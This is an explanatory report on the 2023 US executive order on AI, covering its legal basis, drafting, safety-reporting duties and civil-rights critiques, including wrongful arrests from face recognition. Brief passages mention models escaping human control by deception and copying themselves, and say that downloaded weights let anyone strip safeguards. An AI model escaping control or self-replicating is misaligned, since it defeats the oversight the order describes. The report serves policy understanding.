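# Civil liberties and industry interests in the 2023 US executive order on AI

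## The order and the groups that tried to shape it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The official text fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Some actions concerned who was building the most powerful AI models, how the builders guarded them, and what their safety tests had found. Others concerned discrimination in hiring and housing, police use of AI, and the personal data that agencies buy. AI companies, civil-rights and privacy organisations, research institutes and government departments had each pressed for particular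 content, and they disagreed afterwards about who had succeeded.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

A president uses an executive order to tell federal agencies what to do. No statute defines executive orders or gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order still has the force of law when the president can trace it to the Constitution or to a statute. The Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch and commander of the armed forces, while Congress can use a statute to give the president some of its own power.

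The best-known case on the limits of executive orders arose in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorised it. In a separate opinion that judges still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

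Biden could therefore direct the Secretary of Labor to write guidance on AI in hiring as head of the executive branch, but he needed a statute to oblige a private AI company to do something. Section 4.2 of the order uses two. It invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. It invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for emergencies with foreign causes, to have Commerce propose rules requiring cloud companies to report on foreign customers who train large models and to ensure that resellers verify those customers' identities. Commerce had 90 days to require the developers' reports, but it only had to propose the cloud rules, so cloud companies would have no duties under them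 until Commerce completed a full rulemaking.

In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, President Biden (2023) said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used". The reporting power in the order is narrower, since companies must hand over information, including test results, but no clause lets an official delay a release.

Section 13 says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and that agencies must carry it out within existing law and available funding. A tenant whom a screening program wrongly turned away might still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, but the order does not give them a new one. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, similarly describes the order as applying primarily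 to the government rather than to the private sector.

The president also has less control over some federal bodies than others. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, so that a president could dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC. Where the order addresses these agencies, it "encourages" them to consider using their powers as they see fit and, as Harris and Jaikaran note, sets no deadlines. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the order "specifically instructs" the FTC to use its rulemaking authority, but the order only encourages the commission to consider whether to do so.

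In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, overruling the 1935 precedent that had protected them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the reasoning also casts doubt on similar protections at other agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination. A president who issued the same order today would have much more power over the FTC, but it is less certain that the order's wording would change. The Court had already ruled in Trump's first term that a president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, yet the 2023 order still only encouraged that bureau to act. Its drafters seem to have followed a statutory list of independent agencies, regardless of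 whether the president could fire their heads.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. An order's content is safe from such reversals only if Congress writes it into a statute, and Congress had not managed to agree on AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the administration's reliance on executive power to that failure, and Biden himself said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act". The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes executive orders as among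 the most expedient tools a new president has for changing policy, and Trump used one on his first day to revoke Biden's.

### From the Blueprint to the signing

The administration made its first broad statement on AI in October 2022, a year before the order, when the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This non-binding document set out five protections for people affected by automated systems. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, published an AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

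By the spring of 2023 chatbots and image generators had drawn public attention to a handful of companies, and on 4 May four chief executives came to the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The White House (2023) listed the national security adviser, the commerce secretary, the president's science adviser and the heads of domestic and economic policy among the officials taking part. *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that they discussed how transparent AI systems are, how to evaluate their safety and how to secure them against attack. Those subjects are closer to the order's eventual safety section than to its civil-rights section, though officials also pressed the companies to comply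 with the Blueprint. Hunton's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* records that the administration presented the meeting as part of a wider effort to hear from advocates, researchers and civil-rights organisations as well as companies. This shows whom officials said they were consulting, but not how much influence each group had.

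In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and labelling. Biden signed the order on 30 October, the day before Vice President Kamala Harris left for an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The order stayed in force for just under fifteen months.

### How the order is laid out

Section 1 states the order's purpose, section 2 its eight principles and section 3 its definitions. Sections 4 to 11 give the instructions, with one section for each principle in turn. Section 12 creates a White House council to coordinate the work, and section 13 contains the legal provisos.

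| Section | Subject | Principle, in short | An instruction it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Safety and security | AI must be safe and secure | Commerce requires reports on the largest models |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | Promote responsible innovation and fair competition | State and Homeland Security speed up visas for AI specialists |
| 6 | Workers | Support American workers | Labor publishes best practices for employers |
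| 7 | Civil rights | Advance equity and civil rights | The Attorney General reports on AI in criminal justice |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers, students | Protect people who use or buy AI | The health department starts an AI safety programme |
| 9 | Privacy | Protect privacy and civil liberties | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews personal data that agencies buy |
| 10 | Government use | Manage the government's own AI risks | OMB sets minimum safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety |
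| 11 | International work | Lead abroad | State leads work on an international framework |

Section 4 of the order takes up more than eight pages of the Federal Register, and Harris and Jaikaran find 27 requirements in it, involving over 30 federal bodies. Section 9, on privacy, takes up about one page, but privacy also comes up in the sections on health, education, workers and government use. Length is therefore a poor measure of importance, though it does give an idea of where the drafters went into most detail.

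### Models, weights, computation and red-teaming

An AI model is the part of a computer system that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it does with an input, and a large model has billions of them. The developer sets them through training, which means running the model on a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the outputs fit the data better. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer, train it further and remove its safeguards. This is why the order's safety section requires developers to report who holds the weights of the most capable models and how the weights are protected, and why section 4.6 sets up a separate public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download.

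Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The order provisionally required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the general threshold for models in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run slower. Harris and Jaikaran cite 2023 estimates that no model had yet been trained with enough operations to reach the general threshold, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it.

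The order uses computation as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which are harder to measure. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, but nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before it exists. The order's target is the "dual-use foundation model", which is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. To qualify, a model must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it becomes good at them. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model still counts if its developer has fitted safeguards against these uses.

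Red-teaming is the main way to look for flaws in an AI system after it is built. Testers act as an attacker or a careless user and try to make the system fail or cause harm. The order's definition covers misuse, unforeseen behaviour and "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so testing for racial bias can count as red-teaming, just as testing for help with a pathogen can.

### The camps

The large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, build the most expensive models and were likely to file most of the new reports. They had direct access to senior officials from at least May 2023.

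Businesses had different interests in the order. Trade groups represent companies that buy AI or build products on it as well as those that make it. Some developers, notably Meta, publish model weights for anyone to use, so a restriction on open weights would hurt Meta much more than OpenAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not at the May meeting, which an official said was for "companies currently leading in the space" (Fortune, 2023). Google and Microsoft rent out computing power as well as building models, so rules for cloud companies affect them more directly than Anthropic. The order's second principle refers to dominant firms using chips, data and computing power to disadvantage competitors, language that a start-up could welcome more readily than an incumbent.

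Civil-rights and privacy groups are concerned first with the people automated systems make decisions about, such as job applicants, tenants and defendants. Kara Williams, a fellow at one such group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reviewed the order a week after it was signed. In *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say?*, Williams (2023) singled out the order's recognition of the link between privacy and AI.

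Security-minded think tanks worry most about catastrophic misuse of AI, such as help with biological weapons, and about systems that escape human control. Philanthropic donors fund part of their work, and critics later cited this funding to allege regulatory capture, meaning that the rules served the regulated firms, or a group close to them, instead of the public.

The agencies also had interests in the order. For example, it gave NIST a leading role in testing standards and left military and intelligence uses of AI largely to a separate memorandum.

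These camps overlap. Developers and security-minded researchers shared an interest in testing powerful models, and civil-rights groups also wanted testing, but for different harms. Kamala Harris said at the signing that the Blueprint had come out of meetings with computer scientists, civil-rights leaders, legal scholars and business leaders, and that later talks with AI companies were meant to commit the companies to its principles.

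### Why authorship is hard to trace

Only the president signs an executive order, but the president has usually done little of the drafting. Richards describes the usual process, drawing on scholarship based on interviews with former officials. An official writes a first draft, either at the president's request or because an agency wants a policy that it cannot impose on other agencies alone. OMB circulates the draft, and the agencies argue over its exact wording, commonly through at least three versions and three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check that it is legal, and the White House staff secretary makes sure that the relevant offices around the president support it. Some orders skip some of these steps. The published text does not show who changed which sentence.

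A similarity between a clause in the 2023 order and an earlier proposal is weak evidence on its own that the proposal shaped it. A company may have asked for red-teaming, a think tank may have recommended it, and the official who wrote the clause may have read both or may have already known the practice from computer security. A proposal published after the signing cannot have been a source. A shared odd detail, such as an unusual number or a distinctive phrase, is stronger evidence than a shared aim. Public thanks are fairly weak evidence: Biden credited civil-rights leaders with helping on the anti-discrimination measures and, minutes later, thanked AI businesses "for educating us on this as well". The strongest evidence is an acknowledgement in the order itself. Section 10.1 lists safeguards for government AI, including notice to the people affected and human review of adverse decisions,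 and states that they derive from the Blueprint and from NIST's framework.

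## The White House view: one order for present and future harms

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran the drafting, refused to choose between the harms AI was already doing, such as biased tenant screening, and those it might do later, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon. He said his job was "to lose sleep over both". He and his colleagues presented the order as a single policy covering both kinds of harm. Several commentators thought it was closer to a set of lists, one for each group that had pressed the White House.

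### Inside the drafting

Reed, now head of AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*, held regular meetings on the subject in the Roosevelt Room, near the Oval Office, where national-security and economic officials pushed for different approaches. One senior official, Ben Buchanan, was a Georgetown professor who studied cybersecurity and AI. He had joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and became special adviser on AI in June 2023. Another, Arati Prabhakar, was Biden's science adviser and ran the office that had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the administration's main civil-rights document on AI.

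Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press described the president's role in an article that Fortune (2023) published on the day of the signing. Biden's science advisory council spent two meetings on AI, and his cabinet discussed it at two others. In June, Biden told civil-society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. On the Thursday before the signing, he went through the order with his aides in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70. Reed recalled that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of such fakes led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content.

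White House officials supplied much of this account, which flatters the president. It is better evidence of the time he spent than of his effect on the text. His interest may have put labelling in the order, for example, but the provisions on it were slow and didn't bind companies. Section 4.5 gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing techniques and another 180 days to write guidance. OMB then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label the government's own content. If each step took all the time allowed, the last would finish in June 2025, five months after Biden's term ended. Nothing in the section requires a company to label anything.

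Some of the help came from outside the government, including from the research institute RAND. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, cite aides who said that former president Barack Obama also helped draft the order. The Blaze, summarising a report by NBC News, says that Obama gave his input to Reed, the chief of staff Jeff Zients and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. These accounts come from the two presidents' aides, who had some reason to give Obama credit.

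Buchanan looked back on the work in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He had once imagined that a president makes a decision and the rest follows, but he found that the process was much longer. He said that Sullivan, Reed and Biden had consistently backed his team, and that he had more control after he moved to the chief of staff's office and domestic policy. He also said that corporate lobbying strongly influences government decisions and that his colleagues had resisted a fair amount of it. His main example was the limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Nvidia opposed, so the interview is weak evidence about lobbying over the order. By the time of the interview, Buchanan was also advising Anthropic and other AI companies.

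### The case for doing everything at once

The officials' case was partly about timing. Biden believed that the government had acted too late on social media, and Zients recalled an instruction to move at least as fast as the technology. The administration could not count on Congress, so it had good reason to put everything it could lawfully do into one order, whether it addressed present or future harms.

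The officials also denied that safety and progress were opposed. Prabhakar described the job, in E&E News' *Her job*, as managing the risks "so that we can seize the benefits". Buchanan argued this at more length in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. He said early railways had many accidents until companies and the government worked out safety standards, after which accidents fell and trains ran faster. He used this example to support the administration's "light touch", which relied mostly on standards rather than regulation. The example only partly supports that approach, because American railway safety also owed a good deal to regulation. Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893.

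Buchanan gave a different reason for treating present harms mainly through guidance and enforcement. He told the Washington AI Network (2024), a policy podcast, that discrimination in housing and healthcare was already illegal and that using AI does not excuse it, so the remaining task was to modernise the rules and enforce them. For the most powerful models, the administration used the Defense Production Act to obtain safety-test results in more detail than the companies had promised to publish. On this reasoning, the two halves of the order differ because existing law left different gaps, and the difference need not mean that officials cared more about one half.

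The order still required little of AI companies, given that the government expected the technology to transform the country. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* put this to Buchanan in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview after the administration had left office. Buchanan replied that officials need to understand an action before they take it, and that his team had been building a foundation for whoever came next. He gave the example of the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body for testing advanced models. This is a reasonable defence of an order full of studies and consultations, though it depended on the next administration wanting to build on that work.

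### Where the text joins the two kinds of harm

In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported in December, Prabhakar called the order "the first broad cohesive action" on AI in the world. Nobody disputed that the order was broad, but its cohesion depends on how well its parts work together.

The Federal Register text defines red-teaming to cover discriminatory outputs as well as misuse, so one round of tests can look for both. This is the best evidence that one order can address both present and future harms. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the voluntary commitments of July 2023 also covered both, since the companies had agreed to test for bias and discrimination as well as security threats.

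Section 4.1 does something similar with facilities. It directs NIST to help provide testbeds for rigorous and repeatable testing, in coordination with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. Under the same clause, which refers to the order's privacy section, the testbeds should also support privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less about the individuals in it. One of these, differential privacy, usually works by adding random noise to a result, so that including or leaving out any one person's record barely changes the odds of any particular answer. A researcher can then publish facts about a group with a provable limit on what anyone could learn about a member. Engineers working on such technologies could use facilities set up under the order's safety section.

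The safety section also deals with some harms already happening. Its provisions on synthetic content cover sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Section 4.8 orders a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI and requires it to address uses that may affect people's rights as well as their safety. The section puts the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's post, jointly in charge of the work.

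A panellist at the CSIS event thought the finished memorandum read as if it came from a different administration than the order and the Blueprint. Buchanan answered with Walt Whitman's line "We contain multitudes" and said the same people had written the administration's AI policy. His claim is only partly right. Section 4.8 connects Reed's office to both the order and the memorandum, but Buchanan himself credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at the science office. He described the order as a narrower and more concrete version of the Blueprint's vision.

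The join is weakest where companies had a legal duty. Section 4.2 requires developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results, eventually on the basis of guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, the section listed the subjects on which developers had to hand over any results they had:

- lowering the barrier to biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them
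- using software to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself

The list does not include discrimination, so a company that had tested its model for racial bias could leave those results out of its interim report. NIST could add bias tests later, but when Buchanan described the coming guidance in June 2024, his first example was testing for biological-weapons risk. The order's definition of testing treats bias as part of safety, but its interim reporting duty focuses on security.

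### Something for every constituency

The day after the signing, Kevin Roose (2023), in *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril*, wrote that the order had "a little something in it for almost everyone". He listed reporting rules for people who feared human extinction, action on housing and criminal justice for researchers worried about bias, and easier visas and no licensing requirement for companies. Roose thought the order struck a careful balance. But Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), called it a "laundry list" and suggested that the White House was trying to "paper over" tension between rival factions, some of them influential in the Democratic Party.

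Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a harsher version of the complaint in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He described the order as a collection of requests from interested constituencies, with no clear owner and no scientific consensus behind it. He thought the passages written to mention each constituency would do harm, because agencies with no background in technology could use them to justify further rules. Neil Chilson (2024) of the Abundance Institute told a House committee that the order was atypically long, at just under 20,000 words, and contained dozens of deadlines. The American Security Project objected that the order responded to an alarming threat with bureaucracy and delegated goals that the government had already stated.

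Sinofsky was wrong that nobody owned the order. Reed ran the drafting and stayed in charge afterwards. In January 2024 he convened the council of senior officials that coordinated the work, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The complaint about lists is also a little unfair, since an agency can easily ignore an instruction that doesn't name an official and a date. A year after the signing, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions on schedule. That is the administration's own count, and many of the actions were reports or guidance, so it shows that the list got agencies working, but not how much harm they prevented.

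The critics had a stronger case about priorities. Section 2 tells agencies to adhere to all eight principles "as appropriate" and does not say which should prevail when they conflict. The closest thing to a ranking is the timetable. An official told reporters before the signing that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines, which was broadly true. Commerce had 90 days to require reports from developers, while the Attorney General had a year to report on AI in criminal justice. There were exceptions, such as the Labor Department's 45-day deadline to ask the public which AI-related occupations were short of American workers.

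### A conflict the order postponed

The order's principles of safety and of innovation and competition conflict in section 4.6, which covers powerful models with downloadable weights. Publishing a model's weights helps small companies and independent researchers, but the developer can then no longer enforce any safeguards. The section refers to "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and does not resolve the conflict. It gives the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on voluntary, regulatory and international measures and report to the president, and it does not favor any of these measures.

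The reporting duty in section 4.2 also leaves the question of open models unsettled, because it does not prohibit developers from publishing a model's weights. Roose expected some safety activists to be disappointed that the order had not blocked open models, while Sinofsky feared that its definitions would be used against such models.

There was a good argument for waiting. By 2023 estimates, no model of any kind had yet passed the general computing threshold for reporting, so officials had some time to study the question. Agencies had prepared the report by July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The conflict was also between safety and innovation, so it counts more against the idea that the eight principles are in harmony than against Reed's view that the government should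 worry about present and future harms together.

The drafters chose security over privacy in the rules for cloud computing. Section 4.2 directs Commerce to propose that foreign resellers of American cloud services keep records of their foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, with the times of access. It also requires limits on who else can see those records. Foreign cloud customers had little political influence in Washington. Open weights, however, mattered to Meta, start-ups and many researchers, which may be part of why the White House asked for a report on them instead of making a rule.

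## The civil-liberties view: progress on discrimination, a gap on policing and intelligence

Civil-rights and privacy groups judged the order mainly by how it would address harms that AI was already causing in housing, hiring, public benefits and policing, and they wanted binding rules for those uses. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sent its own requests to Vice President Harris in August 2023, in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI*. Most of the groups welcomed the signed order's measures on discrimination, but several thought it did too little about policing, and some critics objected to its exemption for intelligence work.

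### The evidence of present harm

On the day of the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) said companies were using people's own data to set their mortgage rates and to deny them housing or jobs. Its press release gave no cases, but Keegan and other reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, described several in their notes on the White House's summary of the order. Landlords often screened tenants with algorithms that could confuse one person with another. Latino applicants were at particular risk because they tend to have fewer unique surnames. In hiring, the reporters uncovered documents in 2021 showing that more than 20 public agencies used AI-powered screening software. Those documents are better evidence of how widely the software was used than of how often it treated anyone unfairly.

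Public agencies' own systems had also caused trouble. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* (2023) mentions a tax-service algorithm that disproportionately selected Black taxpayers for audits. The Markup had investigated a formula, overseen by the federal health department, that decides who gets a donated liver. A change to the formula took livers away from several poorer Midwestern and Southern states. Executives in the coastal states that gained livers thought this was appropriate, so people disagreed about whether the formula had done harm.

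The evidence on policing was more damning. Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen, and The Markup and Gizmodo found in 2021 that one widely used product disproportionately predicted crime in lower-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Reporters later checked its forecasts for a New Jersey police department and found that fewer than 1 in 100 matched a reported crime. Politico found that police in New Orleans mostly used face recognition to look for Black suspects, and that it failed to identify the right person more than half the time. The homeland security department's inspector general found that its border and immigration agencies and the Secret Service had broken the law when they bought people's location data.

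### Wrongful arrests after false matches

The best-known cases involve face recognition. Police give the software a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and it searches a database for the most similar faces. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face it returns belongs to someone innocent, and the closest ones may look a lot like the suspect. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler describe how an officer then puts the lookalike's photograph in a line-up beside people who resemble the suspect less, and the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. In other cases, the only check was an officer comparing two pictures by eye.

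Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank thefts in Maryland, where she had never been. Someone had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in three counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list for police and private investigators, and a member ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma, but the detectives did not check where she had been.

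In August 2023 the public knew of five Black men whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Wessler, a deputy director of the ACLU's speech, privacy and technology project, later counted at least seven people, nearly all of them Black. In 2026 Yu and Wessler listed 14, and by June the total was 15, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). It also mentions a North Carolina man, whose case had just come to light, who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky reached a federal judge in November. Neither he nor the North Carolina man is on the list of 14, so the known total is now at least 16.

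Counts vary by source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. All of these figures are probably too low, because a case becomes known only if someone finds out that police used the software, and in Williams's case the police did not tell the court. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran.

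The cases have also become more varied. Most of the people wrongly arrested are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies that found more false matches for people of colour, women, and the young and old. But Williams is white, and so is Robert Dillon, the man suing in Florida. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that most algorithms have shown bias in the government's tests, but the top-ranked ones now differ very little between groups. Better software could therefore weaken the argument from racial bias. It would do less about careless detective work, since even an unbiased search can return a lookalike, and it wouldn't address the ACLU's other objection, that face recognition lets the government follow people's movements and would be dangerous "even if it worked perfectly".

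State or local police were responsible for all 14 cases on the list, and a president cannot give them orders. He has more influence over the federal money they spend. In 2021 the ACLU and other groups asked Biden to stop state and local governments from using federal funds to buy face recognition, and to suspend all federal use of it. The 2023 order did neither. The arrests are strong evidence of harm, but it is less clear how many a tougher order would have prevented.

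The limits on police use of face recognition came from elsewhere. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned it. Detroit settled a lawsuit by one of the men it had arrested, and its officers can no longer seek a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law. The judge in Osorio's case wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest that rests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the suit go ahead without deciding it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the detective denies wrongdoing.

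### The verdicts of October 2023

EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, both welcomed the order. EPIC called it a landmark after seeing only the White House's fact sheet. EPIC's *White House Publishes Wide-Ranging AI Executive Order* (2023) repeated the praise the next day, when the full text was out. Much of EPIC's optimism was about federal spending. The government buys AI systems and gives grants to police departments, schools and benefits agencies that buy them, so strict conditions on that money could change what companies build. Those conditions depended on guidance that OMB had yet to issue. EPIC also thought that meaningful limits on how companies collect data for AI would require a strong privacy law, which only Congress could pass.

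Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, praised the administration for using "the levers it can control". She pointed to guidance and standards that shape what companies do, and to the example of the government's own use of AI (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). She was judging the order against a president's limited powers, a less demanding standard than some other groups applied.

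The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, was pleased that the administration had taken civil-rights concerns seriously. It still wanted a civil-rights law covering unintentional harms to groups, which matter for AI because an algorithm can disadvantage one group without anyone intending it. The coalition's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) includes further praise from Alondra Nelson, by then an adviser to the coalition. She had led the work on the Blueprint, so she had a personal interest in seeing the order as a step towards its vision.

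Other groups praised the order at least as warmly. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called it "a bold step" against automated bias. The alliance's president had just joined Biden and Harris at the White House for the signing, which the head of the NAACP (2023), the country's oldest large civil-rights organisation, also watched.

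The sharpest complaints were about policing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law considered the order a meaningful step on discrimination in housing, work and healthcare, but said it did not sufficiently address harmful uses by law enforcement, such as discriminatory face recognition. Seeley George (2023), of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, also called the order positive but described a "gaping hole" where rules for the police should have been. She objected that the order mostly required agencies to write reports on the subject. She wanted to ban AI decisions in identifying suspects, sentencing, parole, pretrial detention, military action, and hiring and firing. She argued that the order's promise of "best practices" made no sense for those uses because no good practice existed. Her group therefore also disagreed with the White House about the order's planned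 guidance on hiring.

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, also wanted bans, though on a narrower set of uses. Its *White House Executive Order on AI* welcomed the order as a true step forward and asked Congress to write the order's principles into law, along with outright bans on certain kinds of biometric recognition (identifying people by their faces or other bodily features). A staff member said the group would also keep pressing the administration to ban specific uses.

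ReNika Moore, who runs the ACLU's racial justice programme, attended the signing and told the Associated Press the same day that the group had met the White House to help ensure that "we're holding the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable". In the quoted remark, she described what the ACLU wanted from the government without judging whether the order delivered it. The ACLU returned to policing in January 2024, when it sent the government a comment on face recognition and predictive algorithms under Executive Order 14074, Biden's 2022 order on police reform (ACLU, 2024).

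According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *ACLU to the DOJ and DHS*, the earlier order already required the justice and homeland security departments and the president's science office to consult civil-rights groups on how to protect people from police technology. The White House could have cited this requirement in response to the complaint about a gap, but it was mostly a process of consultation, and neither order set the limits on face recognition that some groups wanted. Boak and O'Brien contrasted the 2023 order's review of AI in criminal justice with the European Union's planned ban on real-time face recognition in public. The law the EU eventually passed lets police use it in some serious cases, so the contrast was smaller than it looked in October 2023.

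The White House (2023) published a page of praise for the order the day after the signing. It quoted Damon Hewitt, head of the Lawyers' Committee, calling the order "a critical step" against bias, but left out his call for protections against harmful police use of AI. It quoted Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference saying she was gratified, but not her warning that the order must not be the only step. For the Center for Democracy and Technology, it used a post announcing that the order was about to come out. The page made the groups appear to agree with one another, and with the White House, far more than they did.

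### The exemption for intelligence work

Faiza Patel works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York. In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), she gave a mixed judgement. She thought the draft guidance OMB issued just after the order prescribed fairly robust safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights. Because the guidance was for federal agencies in general, it partly filled the gap on policing, at least for federal officers. Seeley George had written her criticism before the guidance appeared.

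Patel's main concern was that the safeguards did not apply to AI in national security systems, the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence, military and similar purposes. She accepted that such work might need different procedures, but argued that principles such as safety and non-discrimination matter at least as much there, and that the order could have applied them even if it relaxed the details. Instead, it left the matter to the separate memorandum, with only a general reference to managing risks to rights.

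Patel also found the boundary of the exemption unclear. An official had told a briefing that it followed a definition in federal law, which covers intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, weapons, military command, and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. Patel objected that a statute or another executive order could protect further systems. The boundary matters most at an agency like the FBI, which does both police and intelligence work, because the rules for a tool may depend on whether the exemption covers it.

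Bishop Garrison of George Mason University argued in the same collection that the government should have published its security guidance at the same time as the rules for other agencies, or earlier, and blacked out only the most sensitive parts. He thought that releasing it later suggested that security needs might outweigh people's rights.

### Members of Congress who claimed a share

In *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order*, Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal and Democratic Senator Ed Markey (2023) applauded the administration "for heeding our call" to include key principles from the Blueprint. The order did include them, but the lawmakers' call was one of many. The White House had written the Blueprint itself, and in September more than 65 organisations, including Access Now, asked for the order to make the Blueprint binding on the government. Jayapal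 and Markey were still calling for face recognition to be prohibited.

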